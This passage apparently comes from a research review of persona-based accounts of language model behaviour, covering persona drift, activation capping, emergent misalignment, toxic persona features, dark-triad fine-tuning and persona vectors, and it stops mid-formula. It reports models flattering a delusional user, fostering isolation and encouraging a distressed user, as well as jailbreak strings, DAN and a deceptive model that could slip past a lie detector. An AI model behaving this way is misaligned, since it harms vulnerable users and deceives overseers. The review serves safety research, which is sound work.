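### Do real models combine cues this way?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the arithmetic on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed the model up to 128 examples of how a psychopathic, Machiavellian or narcissistic person would answer questions such as whether they would do whatever it takes to get what they want. They also tested two personas who believed that morality or life had no meaning. They then measured how likely the model's next answer was to match the persona.

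The probability rose slowly at first, then suddenly, and finally levelled off, as it does in the table. The researchers also pushed the model's activations towards or away from each trait, which acted like a change in the starting odds. They fitted the formula

log odds = b + am + gN^(1 − d),

where b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the push, N is the number of examples, and a, g and d are constants. Its predictions for strengths they had left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

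The constant d measures how far the cues are from being independent. If they were independent, d would be zero and the tenth example would count as much as the first. In the experiment, later examples added less, presumably because they mostly repeated what earlier ones had shown. This makes suppression more effective than the simple example suggests. If d were one half and the first cue still multiplied the odds by ten, bringing out the original character would take 9 cues instead of 3, and bringing out the suppressed one would take 36 instead of 6.

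The close fit is less impressive than the correlation suggests, because the formula has four adjustable constants and many learning processes produce S-shaped curves. Bigelow and colleagues chose personas the models would learn within 128 examples, used small models, and considered only two possibilities at a time, the persona and everything else. The models answered only yes or no, so the experiment shows that they came to agree with a psychopath's statements, but not that they would act like a psychopath.

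The formula also treats each character as fixed, so once the context has selected one, its behaviour should not depend much on how the prompt introduced it. The evidence for this is mixed. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether persona effects measured with one prompt could predict the effects with another. When they reworded the prompt, estimating the effects again gave better predictions than reusing the earlier measurements in all six models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The earlier measurements often remained useful when they changed only the examples in the prompt or the persona's country. The new wording may have selected a slightly different character, or the models may have had no stable character to select.

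Characters may not be separate units in a model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona. The paper describes the default assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers, which could give it values that nobody intended. If so, a model might combine one author's patience with another's prejudice, and a list of whole characters would be too coarse to predict how it behaves.

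The assistant also seems to differ in kind from the other characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models cannot, and suggests that post-trained models do this by recognising the assistant's way of writing. A high starting probability would explain why the assistant appears so often, but not this ability.

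### Obedience and style

Hubinger and colleagues list many things that a language model could be, from a loose collection of rules of thumb to a deceptive agent that wants power. Three alternatives to the simulated-characters view matter most for persona prompts, and they make different predictions: the model merely obeys an instruction, it matches the surface style of the prompt, or it has aims of its own behind every character.

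| Explanation | A cue without an instruction | Traits that the prompt doesn't mention | Text with no assigned speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated characters | Changes the content as well as the tone | Appear if they usually accompany the traits it does mention | Reads like the kind of document it resembles |
| Obedience | Has little effect | Mostly don't appear | No particular prediction |
| Surface style | Changes wording and tone | Appear only if the style brings them along | Continues in the same style |
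| Hidden aims | Has an effect if that serves the aims | Lean the same way under every character | May reveal the aims |

Obedience explains part of the evidence, such as the extra lies agents told under orders in KnownLieBench. But the small networks that Andreas and Joshi trained had never seen an instruction, and they still wrote differently depending on the author. In larger models, a prompt about someone who values tradition also brought out conservative views on subjects the prompt didn't mention.

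An experiment that Marks and colleagues cite distinguishes the explanations more clearly. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. Literal obedience can't explain this, because the prompt didn't ask for German, and neither can surface style, because the model had no German replies from Pangolin to copy.

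Someone who favours the obedience explanation could reasonably reply that an instruction to be Pangolin is an instruction to do whatever Pangolin does. But the model can follow that instruction only if it has stored information about Pangolin and uses it to decide what to write. Obedience is then nearly the same as the simulated-characters view, because the instruction selects the character and the model's knowledge of that character determines what it does.

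Style is harder to rule out because style and content go together in real text. A model trained on archaic bird names might give the old number of states simply because old-fashioned prose often contains old facts. Hunter S. Thompson's toxicity score raised the same problem, and Zhou and colleagues also found sensitivity to wording, as one would expect if surface features mattered. But Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks that learned to separate true statements from false ones in text with no differences in style.

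Some evidence from inside models also suggests that the assistant shares its traits with other characters. Marks and colleagues describe activation patterns that appear when people in the training text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Strengthening one of these patterns makes the assistant behave the same way. Marks and colleagues warn, however, that patterns from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns from later training. If so, researchers would mostly find patterns from pretraining and overestimate how much of the assistant's behavior comes from characters in the training text.

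### Mistakes that no character would make

Models also make mistakes that hardly any person or fictional character would make. Some that can solve advanced mathematics problems have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and some have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues call such cases complicating evidence. They compare the model to a novelist who thinks that water boils at 50°C and so can't write a chemist who knows the correct boiling point.

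Marks and colleagues give similar explanations for other cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned correctly that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user this was incorrect, then corrected itself. They suggest the model had learned two conflicting things about the assistant: that it is knowledgeable and that it says no to apparent trick questions. Some strings of near-gibberish can also make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, although no sensible character would find them persuasive. Marks and colleagues liken this to getting the author drunk.

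These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour only shows that the model lacks skill, very little could count against it. Sometimes there is also a simpler explanation. Most equations of the form X + Y = Z are false, so a model could learn to begin with "no" without representing any character. Marks and colleagues do say that their theory would be contradicted by text that serves some purpose other than portraying the character, as when a novelist uses the numbers in a chemist's dialogue to send coded messages.

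In the online discussion of the essay, a critic argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as well. Training a model on insecure code can produce emergent misalignment, which the essay cites as evidence for its view because people who sabotage code tend to be malicious. But most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. If the model had remained kind, supporters could have said it had taken on the character of a well-meaning amateur. The critic therefore wanted supporters to make their predictions before the experiments.

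The reply was that the training examples add security holes for no apparent reason, and that the trained model should be compared with the model before training. The arithmetic of odds supports the second point. If insecure code is even somewhat more likely to come from a malicious author, training on it should raise the odds of malice, however low they started. But this doesn't tell us by how much, so the critic is right that the theory has mostly explained results after the fact. The critic found the bird names harder to dismiss because they clearly point to the nineteenth century.

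Another objection is to the claim that AI assistants are strikingly human-like. Unlike any human programmer, a model can write a whole file of code in one pass without getting tired or bored, then begin its next session with no memory of having done so. The simulated-characters view is more convincing about what an assistant seems to want and how it treats people than about how it does its work.

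### Is anything behind the characters?

The remaining rival explanation is that the model has aims of its own and uses the characters to pursue them. Supporters of this view often picture the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the assistant as a mask. The view at the other extreme is that the model is like an operating system that runs characters as programs and has no aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several positions between these extremes and are unsure which is right.

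When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats outside the usual chat format, without anything marking it as a user's message, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file, much as a base model would. This is some evidence against the model having strong aims of its own, since such aims might have shown up here.

A coin-flip test gave a different result. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model finish the user's message by saying how the coin landed. One task was a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was a plan to poison a city's water. The model gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the probability problem and 1% to the other. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically gave a higher probability to the outcome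 it preferred, while its base model gave each side about 50%.

We would not expect a pure text predictor to favour either side, so post-training must have changed more than what the assistant says. The model itself may have acquired preferences. The assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, including the user, or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the assistant would prefer. The preference in this test was benign, but a vice could spread in the same way.

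The story could also cause bad behaviour. A model might write the assistant as sincerely helpful at first and corrupt later, because many stories develop that way, such as the television series *Breaking Bad*. The assistant would not be planning to change, but its good character early in a conversation would still be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

Marks and colleagues have two reasons to expect that most goal-directed behaviour comes from characters. A base model can already represent people who pursue all sorts of goals, so post-training can reuse that ability rather than build a new one. Developers also mostly train assistants to do things that a helpful, knowledgeable person might do. But networks can learn to pursue goals without any human examples, as chess programs have done by playing against themselves, and post-training uses more and more computation. Marks and colleagues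 are confident that their account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will remain accurate. In the online discussion, some readers predicted that heavy training on tasks would gradually distort the assistant until it no longer resembled any character in the pretraining text.

Another criticism of the neutral simulator picture is that it treats the training text as fixed. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* points out that people learn from what models write and repeat it in papers and blogs, which later models are trained on. When an explanation spreads this way, it reinforces whatever in the model produced it. Models could therefore push the world towards their own predictions without any character intending it.

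These disagreements affect safety work because, as *Are We Aligning the Model or Just Its Mask* argues, what a training method achieves depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from its persona. Marks and colleagues give an example of bad behaviour that comes from no persona. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know.

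Both models mislead the user, but only the first contains a dishonest character. One reader of the essay proposed training a lie detector on the activations of a model that simulates a lying Alice, then testing it on a model that switches to Bob. If the detector failed on the second model, a search for dishonest characters could miss a model that reliably deceives its users.

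## Can a model take on a bad character without being given one?

In most of the experiments so far, someone gave the model a character, a job with a motive to lie, or a text that sounded like a certain kind of author. A vice that appeared without a supplied persona would be latent in a stronger sense. This can happen when a model moves away from its default assistant persona during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift, or when further training on a narrow subject changes how it behaves on every subject.

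### The Assistant Axis

Detecting drift requires a measure of how far a model is from its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed one for three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had the models answer 240 questions in every role. One question was how the speaker viewed people who take credit for others' work. They used a judge model to remove answers that didn't express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest.

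Each role now corresponded to a point in the space of the model's activations. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was almost the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. It ran from evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other.

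The default assistant lay very close to the professional end of this direction, but well inside the range of roles on the other leading ones. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation of the roles).

A model's position on the axis shows how much its current activations resemble those of the default assistant.

The researchers then pushed activations along the axis to see whether this affected behaviour. When they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

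A similar dimension exists before post-training. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma over the chat version's answers, they found nearly identical main directions, though some similarity was expected because both versions processed the same text. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they gave base versions of Gemma and Llama openings such as "My job is to" and pushed them towards the assistant end of this dimension. The continuations more often described therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have placed the assistant among helpful human characters that the base model already represented.

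The axis measures only one kind of difference between characters. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for finer differences in Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally tracks one recognisable thing. They compared the default assistant with four assigned personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote.

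The assigned personas kept many of the assistant's features and added their own. Of the features that passed the researchers' filters in a middle layer, 44 were present in both the assistant and the personas, but only 7 in both the assistant and the stories. An assigned persona may therefore be partly the assistant playing a role, at least in a small model. None of the four personas was a villain, so the study doesn't show how much of the assistant remains in a villainous persona.

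### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues next had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with each chat model. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and philosophical questions about AI. The chat models had no system prompt. They stayed close to the assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three chat models, whichever model played the user.

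Individual messages showed the same pattern. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or practical instructions kept the model close to its assistant persona. It moved away when users shared something painful, asked it to write in a particular voice, or accused it of hiding behind its training in what it said about itself.

The position of the model's next reply on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position, although the word "drift" suggests that small changes build up. The meaning of that message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. A steady decline in an emotional conversation may therefore mostly reflect the user's messages becoming more emotional, although the model's replies can encourage that.

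A model can also recover from a bad character. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its activations returned to the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated attempts.

Coding may not be as safe as these results suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took a real programming session with 1,242 user turns and copied its context at 12 points. They gave the copies to 23 models and asked questions unrelated to the task, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. In 17 of the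 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.

The change was already present at the earliest point measured and didn't grow steadily. Text from an unrelated session had a similar effect, so the session's particular history probably wasn't responsible. The two studies also used different measures, since Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. The typical change was that a model named Python as its favourite language instead of saying it had no preferences, which is a change of character but hardly a vice.

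Danilov and colleagues found a group of features that were active when Gemma was immersed in a role or a story. These features sometimes also became active when a user expressed strong emotion to the default assistant, which then behaved in a bizarre, theatrical way. Gemma did this immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B took several turns, so a test with only one message per conversation would miss some of the effect.

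### From drift to harm

Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the assistant makes a model more willing to do harm. They began 2,750 conversations by giving the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, and recorded its position on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful requests, such as one for help with a ransomware attack.

The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model later gave harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so a linear relationship with distance would account for 15% to 27% of the variation (0.39² and 0.52²). Much of the rest depends on which character the model moved towards. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the assistant therefore doesn't always produce a bad character, but replies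 near the assistant were very rarely followed by harmful answers.

In this experiment, the researchers assigned the roles and then asked for something harmful, so it doesn't measure how dangerous drift is in ordinary conversations. The evidence for unprompted harm comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen assured the user that they were not losing touch with reality and called them a pioneer. In another, Qwen promised to be the only companion of a user who was cutting off all human contact. When a distressed user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged them and did not treat this as an emergency.

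Nobody had told the models to flatter, isolate or endanger anyone, so their behavior in these cases resembles a habit more than the behavior of a model told to play a villain does. But the researchers were looking for conversations that might go wrong, so the cases don't show how often conversations do go wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

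### Activation capping

If moving away from the assistant contributes to harm, preventing the movement should reduce it. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes the activations h in selected layers according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed, which makes it a floor despite the method's name. If the position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the position back up to 5.

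The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Without capping, they produced harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, compared with at most 4.5% for the requests alone. In Qwen and Llama, the best capping settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall overall on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly.

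Because the original rate was so high, the model still gives a harmful answer to roughly three prompts in ten after a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests they report results on, which probably makes the balance between safety and performance look somewhat better than it would on new tests. They set the floor at about the default assistant's average position, so the method must often adjust ordinary replies too. The four tests may miss the resulting changes, such as in how well the model writes fiction.

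In the case studies, the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping. Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusions, and Llama recognised signs of serious distress. This suggests that the movement along the axis contributed to the bad replies and didn't just accompany them. But as the angel and the demon show, capping limits distance from the assistant without distinguishing good characters from bad ones.

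### Emergent misalignment

Further training changes how a model behaves in all later conversations, not just one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The rate depended heavily on the questions. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Since the code was the same, the model must have been responding to what it implied about the person who supplied it. That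 fits the argument of Marks and colleagues that sabotage points to a malicious author, since flawed code written for a class does not. (Developers now use a similar change of framing as a safeguard.)

This control experiment doesn't always give such a clear result. When Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the educational version led to misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, at least as often as the insecure code (1.8% to 5.2%). At the first step of training, though, the insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the educational version did. In this smaller model, the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter at first but has no visible effect on the finished model's answers.

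Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice in each subject produced broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurd advice, so removing only the obvious errors from a dataset would not remove the risk.

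Losing the habit of refusing harmful requests can't fully explain why the extra training makes a model misaligned. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse such requests. Before the extra training, it gave some bad answers in a few narrow areas but wasn't broadly malicious. Training it on wrong advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became.

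The researchers also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. The model received only a score for each answer and saw no bad advice written by someone else, so it couldn't have copied a villain's style from the training data, but it still became misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

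### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on pretraining text, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most in the misaligned models. They strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether it caused misaligned answers, and kept the ten with the strongest effects.

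The most powerful feature was one the researchers named "toxic persona". In ordinary text it responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it also responds to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Strengthening it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The feature's activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. This activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the researchers saw any misaligned answers.

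Most of the other features in the top ten involved sarcasm, satire or fiction. This suggests that a model trained on terrible advice may sometimes be playing a comedian who says the opposite of what is sensible, rather than a villain. In support of this, models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, and a feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in them.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they studied four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature associated with "uncensored" or "evil" chatbots raised the rate to 62% without any training on harmful advice.

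That is the most dramatic case. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues picked out as suspicious caused misalignment. Randomly chosen features almost never did, so the effect isn't a general result of disturbing the model's activations. The evil chatbot sometimes added that its plans were hypothetical, as if some of the assistant's character remained.

### Harmless facts and personality tests

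*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a model can take on a bad character even when each training example is harmless, unlike examples of bad advice or insecure code. Betley and colleagues trained a model on innocuous biographical facts that matched a notorious figure, and it adopted that figure's persona. The same line of research produced the model that acted as if it were in the nineteenth century after training on archaic bird names.

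This is difficult to explain without some notion of character. A harmless fact about someone's life contains no bad behaviour to copy and fits many people. But several such facts together may fit one person much better than anyone else, just as several weak cues in a prompt can add up to strong evidence. A filter that checked training examples one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used personality tests instead. The dark triad is a group of three traits that psychologists study together: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers trained seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to give the highest-scoring answers to questionnaires for each trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 questions. The table shows the average results on moral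 dilemmas and on three opportunities to gain money by lying.

| Training | Harm endorsed when no moral theory supports it | Harm endorsed for a greater good | Lies out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissistic | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| All three | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

The training answers contained only strong agreement or disagreement with statements, yet the models became more willing to endorse harm and to lie. Some differences between the traits matched those in 318 people the researchers also tested. For example, narcissistic people and models both tended to lie more. Models trained to give the opposite answers scored lower than usual on the dark traits.

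This training used little data, but its subject was not really narrow, since a personality questionnaire describes a character directly. OpenAI's usage rules even prevented the researchers from using 20 of the psychopathy statements with its models. Agreeing with such statements is much closer to endorsing harm in a dilemma than writing insecure code is to praising dictators. The models also chose between fixed answers in the tests, and the training made them worse at following other instructions, so we can't tell how they would treat a real user.

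Whichever trait the researchers trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism in a separate questionnaire. The training seems to have brought out a general type of unpleasant person, with some differences between the three versions.

### Does training reveal a character or create one?

The small amount of training required suggests that the character was already available. Thirty-six answers are probably too few to teach a model what a manipulative person is like, but they might be enough to select such a person from those it already represents. Marks and colleagues also point to work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy. The same directions are involved whether a prompt or training changes the model's character.

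Nadaf tested this more directly by looking for the character before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described a careful one. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a set of directions for each of four unrelated topics. The sets were largely similar, overlapping 657 times as much as random ones would. He then removed these directions from the activations during training on bad advice, or added them to a model without that training.

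| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training with the reckless directions removed | 0.0% |
| Same training with random directions removed | 27.5% |
| No bad training, reckless directions added | up to 45.4% |

The result strongly suggests that training uses something the model already has. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the method may have prevented it from representing a reckless adviser at all. When Nadaf removed them after training instead, misalignment fell by just 36%. By then, the model may have had other ways to produce the behaviour. He also started from a chat model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the directions came from pretraining or post-training.

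In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that different kinds of bad training produce different characters. If training simply selected a ready-made bad character, the results should be much the same. They trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and then asked it whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. It chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, but always chose the aligned description after training on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice.

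The second group of models was no safer. Given ten attempts at each question, the models trained on legal and security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 92% and 97% of the questions, respectively. When asked to pick out their own answers, they tended to recognise the harmless ones but deny writing the harmful ones. They may have been playing a hypocrite. However, a preliminary analysis found that harmful behaviour and self-description corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the activations, so training may have changed one without much affecting the other. If so, "a character" is too simple a description of what the models acquired.

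Training can also damage a model's ability to play characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models from four families answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, before and after training on insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before this training and 73% after it. Training on secure code instead raised the share to 48%.

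The trained models were also less consistent when they answered the same question again as the same person. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop came from the additional training rather than its harmful content. The models did not become detectably worse at general knowledge questions. Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful training both moves the assistant towards a darker character and blurs the distinctions between all characters. A model that is less able to tell characters apart might behave badly in ways that do not match any particular villain.

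The form of the training data also matters. Vetter and colleagues found web documents, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the misalignment features. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material did. Training on text about villains may only improve a model's knowledge of them, whereas bad answers given in the assistant's role are evidence about the assistant. The other model's style could also be responsible, since the experiment changed both the format and the author.

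The evidence supports a mixed answer. The models could already represent malicious and reckless people, which is a capacity in the sense used earlier, but they did not have the habit of acting like them. Before it was trained on a narrow subject, Nadaf's model gave no misaligned answers in 400 attempts at the standard questions. Narrow training turned the capacity into a habit, and the result depended on both the data and the characters the model had learned.

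The bad behaviour can be as easy to remove as it was to create. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original training, lowered the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some of the bad behaviour was still above its original level even after more training, and the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

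## Does safety training remove the bad characters or only make them less likely?

Narrow training made GPT-4o malicious, and a little retraining on good examples undid most of the change. The malicious character may therefore have been in the model throughout, and training may have changed only how readily it appeared. Likewise, the post-training that turns a base model into a polite assistant could make bad characters less likely without removing them. The model's ordinary answers can't settle this, because a bad character would be absent from them whether it had been suppressed or deleted. Researchers have to look for its traits inside the model, mainly with persona vectors.

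### How a persona vector works

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe the procedure. For a trait such as evil, it uses five pairs of system prompts, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, and 20 questions likely to bring it out. Asking every question under every prompt gives 200 answers. The researchers record the model's activations at one layer while it writes each answer, then compute

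v = (mean activation when the answers show the trait) − (mean activation when they show its opposite).

Anything that both sets of answers share, such as grammar and subject matter, mostly cancels out. Suppose a layer's activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and the averages were (5, 3) for evil answers and (5, 1) for kind ones. The vector would be (0, 2), because the averages differ only in the second number.

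To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations h as it writes:

h ← h + αv.

Adding a trait's vector with a positive coefficient α strengthens the trait, and a negative α weakens it. Developers can also add the vector during further training and remove it afterwards, to make the model less likely to learn the trait. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that this training method still changed which requests a model refused, and that the size of the change depended on the trait.

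Steering can also make a model's answers incoherent. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Izawa and colleagues found that this happened sooner when they pushed the model towards a trait than when they pushed it away. For five of the six traits, scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths that had made the model's writing incoherent. Researchers therefore have to check that a steered model's answers still make sense.

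### Traits form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues used persona vectors to find out when four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) form. They studied 17 of the copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developers saved during pretraining and released. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They used a judge model to keep only the continuations that were coherent and showed the intended trait.

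Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method could not find them because earlier copies of the model did not write well enough. The evil vector had about its full effect by 12 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the humour vector had only a weak effect even at the end.

The researchers then added the early vectors to the finished assistant, and the vectors still brought out the traits. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so pretraining had refined them considerably.

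The effects were moderate. When the prompts described Alex, steering raised the final base model's average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. The standard deviation of the change was 26.5, which suggests that most answers hardly changed and a minority became very evil.

The model also seems to have more than one evil direction. The team computed further vectors from dialogues and from short stories. Any two of the three vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5, yet each could make the model more evil in most of the tests based on the other formats. Deleting one direction might therefore leave others that have much the same effect.

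The results partly held for a second model, Apertus-8B. Its earliest available copy, from 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already had usable vectors, and most of them still steered the finished assistant. But evil vectors from the first 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant, though later ones did steer it. The finished assistant could therefore still be steered toward evil, but the claim that an early direction survives all later training fails in Apertus for the most worrying of the four traits. Both models are small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the timing could differ in the largest current systems.

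### What preference training changes

OLMo-3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of post-training, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues could apply the same steering to each one. After supervised fine-tuning, three of the four vectors had more effect than before, perhaps because traits are easier to bring out in a model that follows instructions. Only the impoliteness vector had less effect. The evil and sycophancy vectors lost much of their effect at the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

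DPO shows the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For each pair, it minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(π(better)/π₀(better)) − log(π(worse)/π₀(worse))]).

π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. β controls how closely the training keeps the model to that copy. If the better answer becomes twice as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely, the bracket equals log 20.

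The DPO formula rewards the model for making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one on the training prompts. The model can do this without losing the ability to write the worse answer, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages large changes of any kind. We should therefore expect DPO to suppress bad behaviour more than it removes its cause.

The OLMo-3 results fit this expectation, but they also show that DPO made the model harder to push towards evil by intervening on its internals, as well as improving the assistant's behaviour on familiar prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports that post-training removed most of the effect of different pretraining data on models' scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

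### Bypassing toxic neurons

An older experiment looked at individual neurons. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 that was small and outdated even when they tested it. Some of its layers work as a sum over neurons,

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

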